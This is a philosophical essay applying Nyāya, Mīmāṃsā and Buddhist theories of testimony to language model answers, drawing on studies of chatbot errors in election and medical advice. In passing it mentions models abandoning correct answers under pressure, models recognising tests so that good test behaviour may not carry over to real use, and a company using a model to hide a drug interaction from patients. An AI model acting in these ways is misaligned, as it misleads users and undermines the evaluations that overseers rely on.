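Freschi suspects that classical Indian authors would have treated ordinary clocks and thermometers like gestures, as signs from which people infer something else. A woman who sees the hour hand at eight infers the time, much as she infers fire from smoke. Matthew Dasti, another scholar of Indian epistemology, disagrees. His 2008 paper counts clocks and similar devices as linguistic communication, Freschi's preferred translation of *śabda* as a source of knowledge. Freschi (2013), in *testimony and requisites of witness*, had asked whether a witness's beliefs or her statements matter in testimony. In the online discussion, Dasti accepted that his view might partly depart from Nyāya.

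Dasti's side is stronger when the clock speaks than when it only has a dial, because "It is 8 o'clock" has syntax, and the listener must combine its words just as she would if a person had spoken them. Freschi compares the clock with an example from the philosopher C. A. J. Coady, in which an unknown voice at a call centre tells a customer how much he owes on his phone bill. The employee only reads a number off a screen, and an answering machine could have done nearly as much. If the customer learns the amount from the employee's words, it is hard to see why he could not learn it from the machine's.

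The employee does contribute something, since most employees would stop and query the bill if the screen showed four million euros. On Vācaspati's relaxed interpretation of the trustworthy speaker, the employee has also determined the amount, by reading it off the screen, and wants the customer to know it, whereas the clock has not determined the time and does not want anyone to know it.

Indian authors also tended to count only spoken language as linguistic communication. According to Freschi, they treated reading as inference from written signs to spoken sounds, perhaps because people in classical India read aloud. A chatbot's written answer would then count as inference, but a doctor's letter would too, so the rule doesn't separate machines from people. Freschi thinks we might now drop the rule, since a written text usually has a source whose reliability we can discuss.

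The speaking clock, then, resembles testimony from the listener's side but a thermometer from the speaker's. Recent writers on language models disagree mostly about which side should determine whether a model's answer counts as testimony.

### Does testimony need a person?

In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) argues that Western theories of testimony assume a human speaker. They require someone who intends to tell others something, and whom others can hold responsible and trust, not merely rely on. Elizabeth Fricker, for example, calls automated train announcements "fake testimony", although she accepts that a passenger who learns the voice is automated still has a good basis for believing it. In Annette Baier's account of trust, which many later philosophers adopted, we can trust only someone who could betray us, and machines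 can't betray anyone.

Freiman agrees that machines fail all three requirements and proposes a separate concept, "AI-testimony", with three conditions of its own. The output must express a proposition. An AI system must generate it and an algorithm must deliver it, with no human directly involved. The user must also experience it much as she would experience human testimony. A chatbot meets all three conditions, but a defibrillator that plays a recorded instruction fails the second, as does a phone that reads out a text message from the user's brother.

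In a 2021 paper with Boaz Miller, Freiman introduced the looser notion of "quasi-testimony" but did not develop it. They pointed out that machines could not yet understand puns or cynicism, or deal skilfully with a question out of context. Language models now do these things routinely, so a boundary based on what machines cannot do may not last long.

The definition of AI-testimony has a more serious gap. It implies that a user knows that *p* if an output meeting the three conditions states *p* and *p* is true. It doesn't require the system to be reliable, or even the user to believe the answer. Meera would therefore know when the library opened, even though her model only happened to pick the right year. Gaṅgeśa's localism also implies that she knows, but it at least requires her to take the sentence to be fit.

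The definition may also exclude cases it should cover. In the master's thesis *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) imagines a student who has several models write an essay on the collapse of the Soviet Union and hands in the one she likes best. The professor sees that a model wrote it but still learns something from it about Soviet media. The essay might not count as AI-testimony, because a human was involved in its delivery by choosing it.

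Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, uses an argument from deception to conclude that AI systems can testify and that the notion of quasi-testimony is unnecessary. Billy Wheeler also proposed deception as a test in 2020. He held that a machine can be a testifier if it can deceive or withhold information depending on the situation, as Iizuka (2024) reports in *Taking It Not at Face Value*. Iizuka doubted that the chatbots of the time could do this, but the doubt is weaker now that researchers have measured how models drop correct answers under pressure.

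But something can mislead without being a speaker. A cuttlefish misleads its predators by changing colour to match the seabed, but it doesn't tell them anything. In Nyāya the wish to deceive is a fault that a speaker may have, so we would need to establish that there is a speaker before looking for the fault.

In *Can Machines Testify?*, an undergraduate research paper, Cummins (2026) argues that testimony doesn't require a testifier to be human, or even alive, and that this requirement is an intuitive bias. But it is difficult to know which requirements to keep. Bell makes a similar point against Rico Hauswald, who redefined an epistemic authority so that anything giving strong enough indications of the truth can be one, which would make a tree's rings an authority on its age.

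We could exclude tree rings by requiring a sentence, but we would still need to explain what fixes the sentence's meaning. Nyāya authors used the speaker's intention to decide whether *saindhava* means salt or a horse. Anyone who drops intention from the definition needs another way to decide between such meanings.

### Assertion and responsibility

In *The Testimony Gap*, published in the peer-reviewed journal *Minds and Machines*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue that the "assertions" of machines can justify a belief or an action only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. They draw on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something means taking on a duty to give reasons for it if asked. On this view, a chatbot's advice on doses justifies nothing unless someone, such as a hospital, accepts responsibility for it.

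Suppose, though, that a speaking clock still works in an abandoned station. Nobody is responsible for what it announces, but a woman who has compared it with her watch every day for a month has good reason to believe the time it gives. Sparrow and Flenady could reply that her comparisons, not the clock's "assertion", justify her belief. This seems right, and it means she is using the clock as an instrument.

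Accepting responsibility for a sentence also doesn't make it true. If a company promised ten euros for every wrong birthday its chatbot gave, users would have good reason to expect the money, but only indirect reason to believe the dates. Nyāya holds that whether a reader gains knowledge depends on what produced her awareness, so a promise to pay for errors matters only if it leads the company to prevent them.

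### Taking an answer at face value

How people treat language models doesn't settle whether the models testify. Petruzella (2026) observes that users judge whether AI outputs are true, challenge them, accept corrections from them and cite them as sources, but dismiss outputs about the systems' own inner states. Petruzella calls this inconsistent, and uses Miranda Fricker's distinction between an informant, who tells us things, and a mere source, from which we extract information. Users could become consistent by treating models on every subject either as informants or as mere sources, and the inconsistency alone gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

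Iizuka proposes to classify beliefs formed from a model's output by what the listener does with that output. A listener who takes it at face value forms a belief "by regarding as a testifier", while one who uses it to reach a different conclusion forms a belief "by regarding as an instrument".

Iizuka keeps a clock ten minutes fast, sees it showing 1:55, and concludes that it is 1:45. People can treat human speakers the same way. In a famous anecdote, the investor Joseph Kennedy heard a shoeshine boy recommend shares shortly before the Great Depression and decided to sell his own. The practice is common with chatbots. Iizuka found that ChatGPT often translated the philosophical term "defeat" with a Japanese word for losing a battle or a lawsuit. A translator who knows this can replace the word and still use the rest.

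An instrument used in this way must be stable, meaning that its outputs vary with the facts in a constant way. It need not be reliable, since its outputs may all be false as they stand. A clock that is always ten minutes fast gives its owner knowledge of the time, but one that is sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast doesn't.

For answers that users take at face value, Iizuka offers a simple calculation. Let *a* be the probability that an answer is true, and *b* the probability that the user judges it correctly, accepting it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. The probability that an accepted answer is true is then

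*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

If *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.9, this gives 0.54/0.58, or about 93 per cent. A discerning user could therefore get mostly true beliefs from a mediocre source. Iizuka leaves open how discerning users are.

In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants scored about 0.59 at telling right answers from wrong ones, where guessing gives 0.5. For a user who only accepts or ignores answers, that score equals *b*. Putting 0.59 into the formula gives about 68 per cent, which suggests that this user's judgement improves the odds only slightly over accepting everything.

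The classification works poorly for a user who takes an answer at face value *because* of an inference. Suppose two people read a model's answer that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and both believe it. One simply accepts the answer, while the other has tested the model on fifty capitals and infers that it is probably right about this one too. By Iizuka's test both regard the model as a testifier, although the second person reasons much as she would with a thermometer.

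Language models may also lack the stability that Iizuka requires of instruments. When a developer replaces a model, the patterns in the system's output can change suddenly. A translator who keeps changing the system's word for "defeat" after the new model has started using the right one will introduce errors.

### Treating the model as if it testified

Bell would rather keep the ordinary concept of testimony and use a human testifier as a model of the AI system, in the way scientists use a simple system to study a complicated one. The approach relies on Mary Hesse's theory of analogy. A conclusion carries over from the human to the machine if three things hold:

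1. The human and the machine have similar observable features.
2. In the human case, those features cause or ground the property we want to know about.
3. No known difference between the two breaks that connection in the machine.

Bell applies this to a user who must choose between two AI systems on a subject she doesn't know. Alvin Goldman recommended judging human experts by whether other experts agree with them, their past record, and their interests and biases. Bell expects the same advice to work for AI systems, since none of the differences listed in the thesis seems to affect it.

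However, the list includes training data, which does seem to affect how strongly agreement counts as evidence. Five doctors who examine a patient separately and agree provide strong evidence, while five chatbots trained on many of the same web pages may be repeating one mistake. Doctors can share a faulty textbook too, so the comparison with humans still partly holds, but the user can apply it only if she knows something about how the chatbots were made.

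Bell says the method is meant mainly for questions about the role a system plays, and concedes that it helps less with questions about how the system works inside. The agreement of chatbots suggests we can't always separate the two kinds of question. The method also leaves open whether a machine testifies, because talk of testimony applies only within the model.

In another master's thesis, *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, DuVall (2026) concludes that language models can be credible experts in limited circumstances, but that none of the three main approaches to testimonial justification makes them credible as ordinary testifiers. This combination sounds odd, since most of us learn from experts by taking their word.

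Nyāya makes this less odd because it treats knowing something and wanting to convey it as separate conditions. DuVall's possible explanations likewise include the motives of the companies that own the models and the idea that reliability and truth are not enough.

DuVall also gives a milder version of the second conclusion, that people can trust a model as an ordinary testifier if they do a lot of work themselves. But this helps few people who need an expert, since a patient who could check a model's answer about his two medicines would hardly need to ask it.

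### Four candidates for the speaker

No Nyāya author considered whether a language model's answers come from a trustworthy speaker, but we can apply the school's early conditions for such a speaker to three candidates: the people who wrote the training text, the developer, and the model itself. The fourth possibility is that nobody is speaking.

| Candidate | Has determined the matter? | Wants to convey it as it is? | Produced this sentence for that reason? |
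|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of the training text | Often | Often, to their own readers | Only where the model repeats them |
| Developer | Seldom, except in narrow systems | In a general way | No |
| Model | Doubtful | Only if it has desires | Only if it has desires |

The people who wrote the training text have the best claim to knowledge, but they usually did not write the model's sentence. Freiman argues that a source need not intend to tell anyone anything, and cites Lackey's example of Sylvia Plath's diaries, which editors published after her death. Readers do learn from the diaries, but Plath wrote the sentences they read. No one who wrote about naps and memory wrote that Halvorsen and Pike tested 112 volunteers.

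The developer presumably wants the answers to be accurate, because customers pay for accuracy, but no employee has looked up the obscure clerk's birthday. A clockmaker doesn't know that it is eight now either, but she knows that whenever her clock announces eight, it is eight. The developer of a chatbot that answers questions on any subject can't know that every answer will be right, because some are wrong.

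The developer of a narrow system may know the answers it gives. Freiman describes Helen, a virtual assistant that reported how many COVID-19 vaccine doses people had received, using figures from the World Health Organization (WHO) dashboard. Freiman counts Helen's answers as AI-testimony because no human thought of the particular sentence. A Nyāya author could instead call the WHO the speaker and Helen its instrument.

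On the early view, the model itself does not count as a speaker unless it has awareness and desires. Bell presumes that current systems lack mental states, but notes that some philosophers, such as Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, are more optimistic. If they are right, the model could be a speaker, though still not a trustworthy one about the clerk's birthday.

So when a language model answers, often nobody is speaking. An early Nyāya author would conclude that the answer is not testimony, even if it is true. On the localist view, however, a fit sentence can still give knowledge.

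### The teacher who recites without understanding

Gaṅgeśa discusses a human speaker who is closer to a language model than the parrot is. The case comes up when an opponent revives the proof of God's existence from the Veda. As Das presents it, the opponent now argues from what the speaker meant to convey. The opponent claims that people could learn the Veda's content only from the Veda itself, so only God could have first meant to convey it.

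Gaṅgeśa replies that human teachers are enough. A teacher uses disciplines such as Mīmāṃsā to work out what the sentences mean, and recites them so that his pupils will grasp the same content. The pupils later teach others, and this series of teachers has no beginning.

But some teachers have memorised the Veda without understanding it. The opponent objects that no intention lies behind their recitation, so it cannot be a source of knowledge. Gaṅgeśa answers that it is enough that someone who understood these sentences recited them to convey their content at some time in the beginningless past.

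A sentence can therefore express an intention that its present speaker does not share. That intention determines what the sentence is meant to convey, but not whether it is true. For truth, Gaṅgeśa relies on semantic fitness.

A language model that quotes a source resembles this teacher. A museum's curator, who knows the opening hours, writes "The museum closes at five" on a web page for visitors, and a model fetches the page and repeats the sentence. Whether or not the model understands it, the sentence still expresses what the curator intended to tell visitors, and a visitor who reads it learns from the curator. The same holds if the model writes "It shuts at 5 p.m.", because the curator would recognise this as what she meant.

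Repeating a source's exact words does not always preserve its claim. If a leaflet states that two medicines are safe together in healthy adults, and the model quotes only "safe together", the quotation makes the claim broader by leaving out the restriction to healthy adults. The uncomprehending teacher avoids this error only if he recites the whole sentence.

The comparison fails when a model recombines text. Suppose one leaflet advises people to take medicine A with food, and another describes medicine B as safe for people over 65. The model writes, "People over 65 can safely take A and B together with food." The pharmacists who wrote the leaflets knew what they were writing, but neither meant this. The sentence may be true, but it doesn't come from anyone who knew it to be true.

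Perhaps someone in a beginningless past said the model's sentence about A and B and meant it, but by that reasoning someone has also meant every sentence that a parrot will ever produce. The teacher's case is different because he received his sentences through a chain of teaching that goes back to the person who understood them, whereas the model's sentence has no such chain.

Some recombination is harmless. For example, a visitor's train may arrive at 4:10, at a station ten minutes' walk from a museum that closes at five. A model that tells her "You will have forty minutes there" has produced a sentence that neither the railway nor the curator intended. If the answer also gives the three facts and their sources, she can reach the conclusion partly from the testimony of people who knew and partly by her own inference. If it gives only the "forty minutes", she has neither anyone's testimony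 for it nor premises from which to infer it.

### Words without an author

Mīmāṃsā philosophers would deny that words need a knower behind them. Gaṅgeśa's opponent trusted the Veda because it has no author whose faults could enter it. In Das's translation, the opponent takes the Veda's permanence as proof that it is free of faults. Freschi connects this with the broader view that words communicate by their own natural power unless something interferes.

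Mīmāṃsā holds that nobody ever composed the Veda, so nobody could have put a mistake into it. No person composed a language model's answer either, but the same argument doesn't protect it from error. The answer was produced seconds ago by a model trained largely on text from people with all four of the faults that Nyāya lists. If many of them repeated a myth, the answer can repeat it too, even when nothing in it identifies them as the source.

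Mīmāṃsā philosophers did not give ordinary speech the same standing either. According to Freschi, the Prābhākara branch held that doubts about an ordinary speaker interrupt the natural power of the words until the listener infers that the speaker is reliable. A user may have the same doubts about a model's answer, but there may be no speaker whose reliability the user could infer.

If a text has no author, nobody can say what it was meant to convey, so readers need rules for interpreting it. Mīmāṃsā, which regards the Veda as authorless, supplied such rules for it, and readers of a chatbot's answers may need similar ones. They can ask the chatbot what it meant, but the reply is more generated text. It may be a sensible interpretation of the first answer without being a report of any intention behind it.

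### Blame, trust and inference

Suppose a chatbot tells a visitor that the museum closes at six, and she arrives at half past five to find the door locked. If the museum's page gave the wrong time, the museum is at fault. If the page was right and the system misreported it, the developer or the company that put the chatbot on its website is more likely at fault. If the answer carried a clear warning that the page was five years old, the visitor bears some of the blame. Freiman calls this a problem of "many hands," following Helen Nissenbaum's description, in which the most obvious cause of a harm may be far removed from the people who made the decisions.

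Blame of this sort doesn't require a speaker. A manufacturer can be responsible for a lift that falls, although lifts assert nothing. If there is no speaker, the visitor can't complain that someone lied to her, but she can still say that the product was faulty or that a company was careless in offering it.

Sometimes a person or company lies through a language model. If a drug company instructs a model to hide the fact that its medicine interacts with another, and a patient reads in the model's answer that the two are safe together, the company has deceived him. It knew the truth, wanted him to believe something else and arranged for him to read it. The company can do this even if the model has no wishes of its own, just as a forger can deceive someone with a letter.

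Whether there is a speaker also affects what a reader's belief can rest on. When a model quotes a pharmacist's leaflet accurately, the patient can take the pharmacist's word, provided he has no reason to doubt the quotation. When it combines two leaflets into a new claim, there is no pharmacist whose word he can take. He can still reason from the model's record on similar questions, as he might with a thermometer, but only if he knows that record. An answer can contain both kinds of sentence in the same paragraph, and he can't tell them apart unless the model marks its quotations.

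## When a listener may believe without checking

A patient who reasons from a model's record on similar questions is reasoning as Nyāya's Buddhist critics thought every listener must. Dignāga and Dharmakīrti accepted only perception and inference as sources of knowledge, so they held that anyone who learns a fact from words has inferred it and needs evidence for the inference. Nyāya philosophers placed most of the requirements for testimony on the speaker, so a listener can learn from a trustworthy speaker without having checked his reliability.

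People who use chatbots often know little about how reliable the answers are. On the Buddhist view, they would have to find out before counting anything in an answer as knowledge. On the Nyāya view, they may start by believing, but Nyāya's reasons for this came from experience with people.

### From the word to the thing

The Vaiśeṣika school, which worked mainly on metaphysics, also classed testimony as inference. Shah, in *Indian Philosophy*, thinks the school had this idea independently but borrowed the explanation for it from the Buddhists, because the only Vaiśeṣika attempts to explain it came after the Buddhist philosophers Dignāga and Dharmakīrti.

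Someone who hears the word "cow", like someone who infers fire from smoke, perceives a sign, relies on a general relation he learned earlier, and becomes aware of something that may be out of sight. As Graheli reconstructs it, the Vaiśeṣika argument runs:

1. Whatever has the word "cow" has a cow.
2. This has the word "cow".
3. Therefore, this has a cow.

In the case of fire, "this" is the hill, which has both the smoke and the fire. Jayanta could find nothing that corresponds to the hill in the case of words. If "this" is the word itself, the second premise would be that the word has itself. If it is the animal, the premise is false, because the word is not on the animal. Jayanta quotes an old remark that we find the word in the mouth and the object on the ground. The two need not exist at the same time, since people can say "Yudhiṣṭhira" centuries after the king's death.

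Whole sentences fit the pattern of inference even less well. To infer fire from smoke, one must already have learned that smoke comes with fire. But a listener can understand a verse that a poet composed this morning without having learned any such connection for that verse.

Jayanta conceded that children use inference to work out which words go with which things. Shah, commenting on Jayanta, goes further and argues that applying anything one has already learned is inference, even recognising a thing by sight. That may be a reasonable use of the word, but if recognising a cow in a field is also inference, calling testimony inference doesn't give listeners any special duty to collect evidence.

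### From the speaker to the fact

Dignāga's inference starts from the speaker's credibility. Applied to John and the well, it runs:

1. What a trustworthy person says is true.
2. A trustworthy person says that there is water in the well.
3. Therefore, there is water in the well.

The second premise poses most of the difficulty. The listener must already have found out that John is trustworthy, and Picascia explains that the listener's evidence for this is John's past statements that turned out to be true. If John has sent her to four wells and all four had water, she can believe him about the fifth. Dignāga extended the same reasoning to matters the listener cannot check, such as heaven.

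Dharmakīrti, Dignāga's most famous commentator, doubted that anyone could establish the second premise. He argued that people speak truthfully or deceitfully because of virtues and flaws in their minds, which nobody else can perceive. A listener might try to infer these from the speaker's words and behaviour, but people can control both. For example, a liar can look the traveller in the eye and offer her bread. John's record doesn't settle the matter either, because people can be trustworthy in some situations and not in others.

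Modern research supports part of this. Picascia cites a large body of work in social psychology finding that people are poor at judging from behaviour whether someone is sincere or competent. This counts against Elizabeth Fricker's view that listeners should keep watching a speaker for such cues throughout a conversation. Recent language models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use, so good behaviour in a test can be the kind of sign Dharmakīrti distrusted.

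Dharmakīrti also held that words have no fixed connection with things. According to Shah, the Buddhist logicians recognised only two relations that could support an inference, causality and identity of nature, and found neither between words and things. Someone who hears that hundreds of elephants are dancing on a fingertip can picture the scene, but there are no such elephants. What causes a sentence is the speaker's wish to express something, so that is what a listener can infer:

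1. A person of sound mind who utters a sentence wants to express what it means.
2. John is of sound mind and says, "There is water in the well."
3. Therefore, John wants to express that there is water in the well.

The qualification about soundness of mind matters because a drunk man may want only to talk. The conclusion is about John, so it would be just as true if he were lying or had mistaken the well.

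Inferring that there is water from John's statement requires a further premise, that John is reliable. Freschi gives the full chain: John says that there is water, so he wants to express this; he is reliable, so what he wants to express is the case; therefore there is water. Graheli reports that Taber found roughly this chain in Śrīdhara, a Vaiśeṣika author, and that Jayanta does not discuss it. Dharmakīrti thought nobody could establish that a speaker is reliable, so the longer chain doesn't meet his objection.

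Dharmakīrti's argument is strongest against a listener who wants a guarantee. Smoke is a good sign of fire because it never occurs without fire, but John's next report about a well could be false however many honest ones he has given. A swindler may tell the truth about four wells so that the traveller will believe him about the fifth. But the argument does not rule out the weaker claim that a good record makes the next statement probably true. Dharmakīrti would not call a belief formed this way knowledge, though it might be enough for a traveller who needs water.

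A language model's answer may have no speaker whose wishes a reader could infer, so she would have to judge how likely the answer is to be true directly from how accurate similar answers have been.

### Knowledge first, confirmation later

In Uddyotakara's commentary, an opponent argues that Gautama's definition of testimony makes it redundant as a separate source of knowledge. If the listener must know that the speaker is trustworthy, she infers from this that his statement is true. If she must know that the statement itself is true, she has to go and look, and so she knows it by perception. Uddyotakara replies that the definition requires neither. It concerns the source of her knowledge, which is a trustworthy person's words, and she need not have identified that source.

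Jayanta answers the Buddhist inferences in a similar way. The inference from credibility starts with a statement that the listener has already understood, so it can only confirm what she learned from the words. The inference to John's intention also depends on prior understanding, because she can't conclude that he wants to tell her about water until she has understood his sentence. If she didn't know his language, she could infer only that some living being wanted to say something.

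These replies show that understanding comes before inferences about the speaker, but they do not remove Dignāga's worry that a listener without evidence may be believing a falsehood. Jayanta responds to that worry by appealing to experience. People act all the time on what others tell them, usually without checking, and mostly get what they wanted. If most of these beliefs were false, people would fail far more often.

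Jayanta gives two examples of what would happen if everyone demanded confirmation first. In the first, a sick woman consults a doctor, who prescribes a medicine. She has no evidence of her own that it works, and without medical training she would need a great deal of time to get any. He argues that if patients in her position made it a rule to doubt their doctors, they would stay ill more often.

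In the other example, a student opens an unfamiliar text and reads in the first pages what it covers and what it is for. She would never study anything if she refused to go on until someone had proved these claims, and if she keeps reading, she will know within days whether the text is worth her time.

In both cases the only reason for doubt would be that doctors and books *can* be wrong. Picascia contrasts this with reasonable doubt, which rests on concrete evidence that the source is unreliable. If the woman had heard that the doctor's last few patients got worse on the same medicine, she should find out more before taking it.

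The Buddhists replied that a sensible person can act while still in doubt. The woman may take the medicine because it is her best option, without knowing that it will help, so she would act the same way on either theory. Picascia objects that Dharmakīrti begins one of his works by stating that knowledge precedes the achievement of every human goal. Dharmakīrti would then have to explain why so many actions that people base on words succeed without knowledge.

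This objection shows that Dharmakīrti is inconsistent, but it supports Nyāya less than it seems to. Success in action is good evidence that people's beliefs are mostly true, but weaker evidence that those beliefs came from speakers who knew. A medicine can cure a patient who took it on a guess. The woman who believes the hidden parrot finds her pot, but early Nyāya authors have to deny that she had knowledge.

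Uddyotakara had faced a related problem. If successful action requires knowledge, and only successful action shows that a person has it, neither can come first. He answered that time has no beginning. The modern scholar Taisei Shida takes this to mean that people have already established the truth of their present awarenesses in earlier lives. Picascia points out that past experience can also give people reason to doubt, since things that looked like silver have sometimes turned out to be tin.

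Jayanta's simpler answer is that people may act in everyday matters before they have confirmed anything, because they will soon see from the result whether they were right. He is stricter about costly rituals whose results nobody can see.

### Does the listener need reasons of her own?

Modern scholars disagree about how much Nyāya requires of the listener. On Picascia's interpretation, a listener needs no evidence that the speaker is reliable, as long as nothing counts against it. Freschi considers two questions from Lackey: whether a listener needs any positive reasons, and whether testimony owes its whole standing to other sources such as perception and inference. She thinks Nyāya authors answer yes to the first and no to the second.

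Freschi's answer about reasons depends on a requirement for knowledge that Nyāya adds and Mīmāṃsā does not. A man who sees his father speaking may meet this requirement by also hearing his father's voice, or by knowing from a recent test that his eyes are good. For testimony, the requirement is that the speaker is reliable.

Much of the disagreement disappears once we distinguish having knowledge from confirming it, since Picascia is right about what the first requires and Freschi about the second. John's trustworthiness is a fact about John, and it can give the traveller knowledge even if she has never thought about it. Freschi herself describes trustworthiness as a quality of the source and denies that it is a premise in an inference. The traveller needs a reason of her own only when she wants to settle whether her belief is knowledge.

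The dispute over whether Jayanta recognised a stage of understanding without belief is also relevant here. Graheli denies that he did, following Bimal Krishna Matilal, a modern philosopher who worked on both Indian and Western thought. Graheli points to Jayanta's remark that a statement gives the listener a definite awareness, not just an impression.

Taber accepts that remark. He bases his own distinction on the Nyāya doctrine that people discover the truth of one awareness through another. As he reads Jayanta, the words first evoke a belief, and the listener then becomes explicitly aware that the belief is true. On either interpretation, the listener believes without waiting for reasons.

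### Voting information from chatbots

Freschi cites Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, as a Western opponent of reducing testimony to inference. Reid thought that God had given people a tendency to tell the truth and a tendency to believe what others tell them. Believing others is safe only because people commonly tell the truth. People also tend to believe chatbots, and whether this serves them well depends on how often the answers are true and what happens to those who act on them.

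The American midterm elections of November 2026 provided some evidence about Jayanta's argument. Questions about voting test it well because they concern ordinary facts and people ask them in order to act. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner 2026) describes a study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Researchers put common voter questions to seven chatbots and AI search tools and collected 151,872 answers across 63 closely fought races. They found significant gaps between answers in English and in Spanish.

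McQue (2026) covered the study for the American broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9 per cent of October's answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. In 5.9 per cent of answers, the error could lead a voter to miss a deadline or go to vote on the wrong day, for example.

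Error rates varied widely around the average. ChatGPT's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated one time in ten, Copilot's one time in four and Claude's one time in three. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the website.

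Someone preparing to vote may ask how to register, by when, where to go, what to bring and whether she can vote by post. If errors occur independently, a source that is wrong one time in ten will get at least one of these five questions wrong about 41 per cent of the time. A source that is wrong one time in three will do so about 87 per cent of the time.

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a report by ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, found a similar level of error. Of the answers to general questions in English, 29 per cent were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, and 12 per cent could have misled users in ways that affected their ability to vote. Two answers from the model Muse Spark put Election Day on 4 November, a day late.

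Other results are more encouraging. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that people in the UK who used chatbots to look up political issues learned roughly as much as people who used search engines. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports an experiment with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, in which popular chatbots mostly pushed back against false stories from foreign states and did better than search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both.

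These findings are compatible. People have written plenty of refutations of a false story that has been in the news for months, while a registration deadline may have changed since the model was trained and may differ between states. A voter who has seen a chatbot handle propaganda well has therefore learned little about whether it will get her deadline right.

### Medical questions

Jayanta's own example was medical, and *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, reports an experiment close to it. Three doctors wrote ten cases, such as one about a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on what the patient in each should do. The choices ranged from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

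The researchers then asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine themselves in these situations. They assigned participants at random to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions they had in mind. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

The models did well when the researchers gave them the whole written case. They did less well in conversation with participants, as these percentages show:

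| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the whole case | Chose the right course of action, given the whole case | Mentioned a relevant condition in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7 | 64.7 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2 | 48.8 | 67.0 |
| Command R+ | 90.8 | 55.5 | 73.2 |

Participants who used a model did even worse, naming a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and choosing the right course in fewer than 44.2 per cent. The comparison group chose the right course about as often, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

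To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message left out important information, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

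Participants also left out some of the models' correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and 34 per cent of these were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 at the end, and 38.7 per cent of those were correct, so their selection was only slightly more accurate than the models' full list.

Unlike these participants, Jayanta's patient sees a doctor who can examine her and knows which questions to ask. A chatbot's user has to decide which symptoms to mention, so the answer may be right for the symptoms she mentioned and still be wrong for her. Nyāya's account of testimony covers whether the speaker knows the matter, but here the speaker can know it only if the listener describes it first.

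The experiment is limited evidence about present chatbots because the participants were acting out cases and all three models are now old. But *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined a newer product, which OpenAI launched in January 2026 partly to advise people on how urgently to see a clinician. According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), which introduces another test of such advice, ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 51.6 per cent of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8 per cent of cases that people could have handled at home. These were written cases, so the errors cannot be due to patients forgetting to mention a symptom.

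Chatbots may do better on less demanding tasks. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered 5,960 American adults one of three chatbots to help them prepare for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the medical safety of all three similarly high, and users of the two specially designed chatbots felt prepared and confident about what to ask more often than users of the third. Feeling prepared doesn't guarantee a correct decision, and the study had no group without a chatbot. But these users had an upcoming appointment with a doctor who could correct a mistake.

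Jayanta's appeal to general success therefore doesn't apply to chatbots as a whole. People who use them to follow politics seem to do about as well as people who use a search engine, but people who used them to decide what to do about symptoms did no better than people who didn't.

### When an error rate is a reason to doubt

Chatbot users have heard that chatbots can be wrong. By Jayanta's standard, this alone is no reason for doubt, since his patient also knows that doctors can be wrong. But the voting study measured an error rate, and it is less clear whether that counts as a reason for doubt.

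A ground for doubt can be concrete without pointing to a particular statement, provided that it concerns this source on this kind of matter. Suppose a patient learns that her doctor gave the wrong medicine to three of his last ten patients. She still has no information about her own prescription, yet she would be foolish to take it without asking someone else. Jayanta would surely accept this evidence as a ground for doubt. One could argue that a general error rate of one answer in ten shows only a possibility of error, because it doesn't single out the answer on the voter's screen, but the same is true of the doctor's record.

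A voter who knows that Claude answered a third of October's voting questions wrongly therefore has a concrete reason to doubt what it tells her about a registration deadline, but not what it tells her about the boiling point of water. The 13.9 per cent average is less useful to her, because accuracy in the study depended more on the chatbot than on the question.

Error rates also go out of date. CyberScoop, a computer security news site, reports that two chatbots that had made errors in an earlier study of election information made none in follow-up tests in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan in 2026. But ChatGPT's lists of candidates in primaries for governor were incomplete 88.9 per cent of the time, and fewer than 40 per cent of answers linked to a state election website. A voter who relied on the old error rate would have doubted true answers and might not have suspected that they were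 incomplete.

Nyāya authors did not say how high an error rate must be before it calls for checking. Jayanta's patient suggests that the answer depends on what checking costs, because he lets her believe partly on the ground that she would need so much time to find independent evidence. We can put this in modern terms. If an answer has probability *e* of misleading the listener, acting on it would then cost her *L*, and a reliable check costs *c*, checking is worthwhile when

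*e* × *L* > *c*.

In the voting study, *e* was 0.059. If looking up the deadline on the state's election website takes two minutes, checking is worthwhile whenever a lost vote matters more to the voter than about 34 minutes of her time. It probably does for most people who intend to vote. The patient with a medical question has a harder choice, since a doctor's appointment takes much longer than two minutes, but a mistake can also do her far more harm than a lost vote would.

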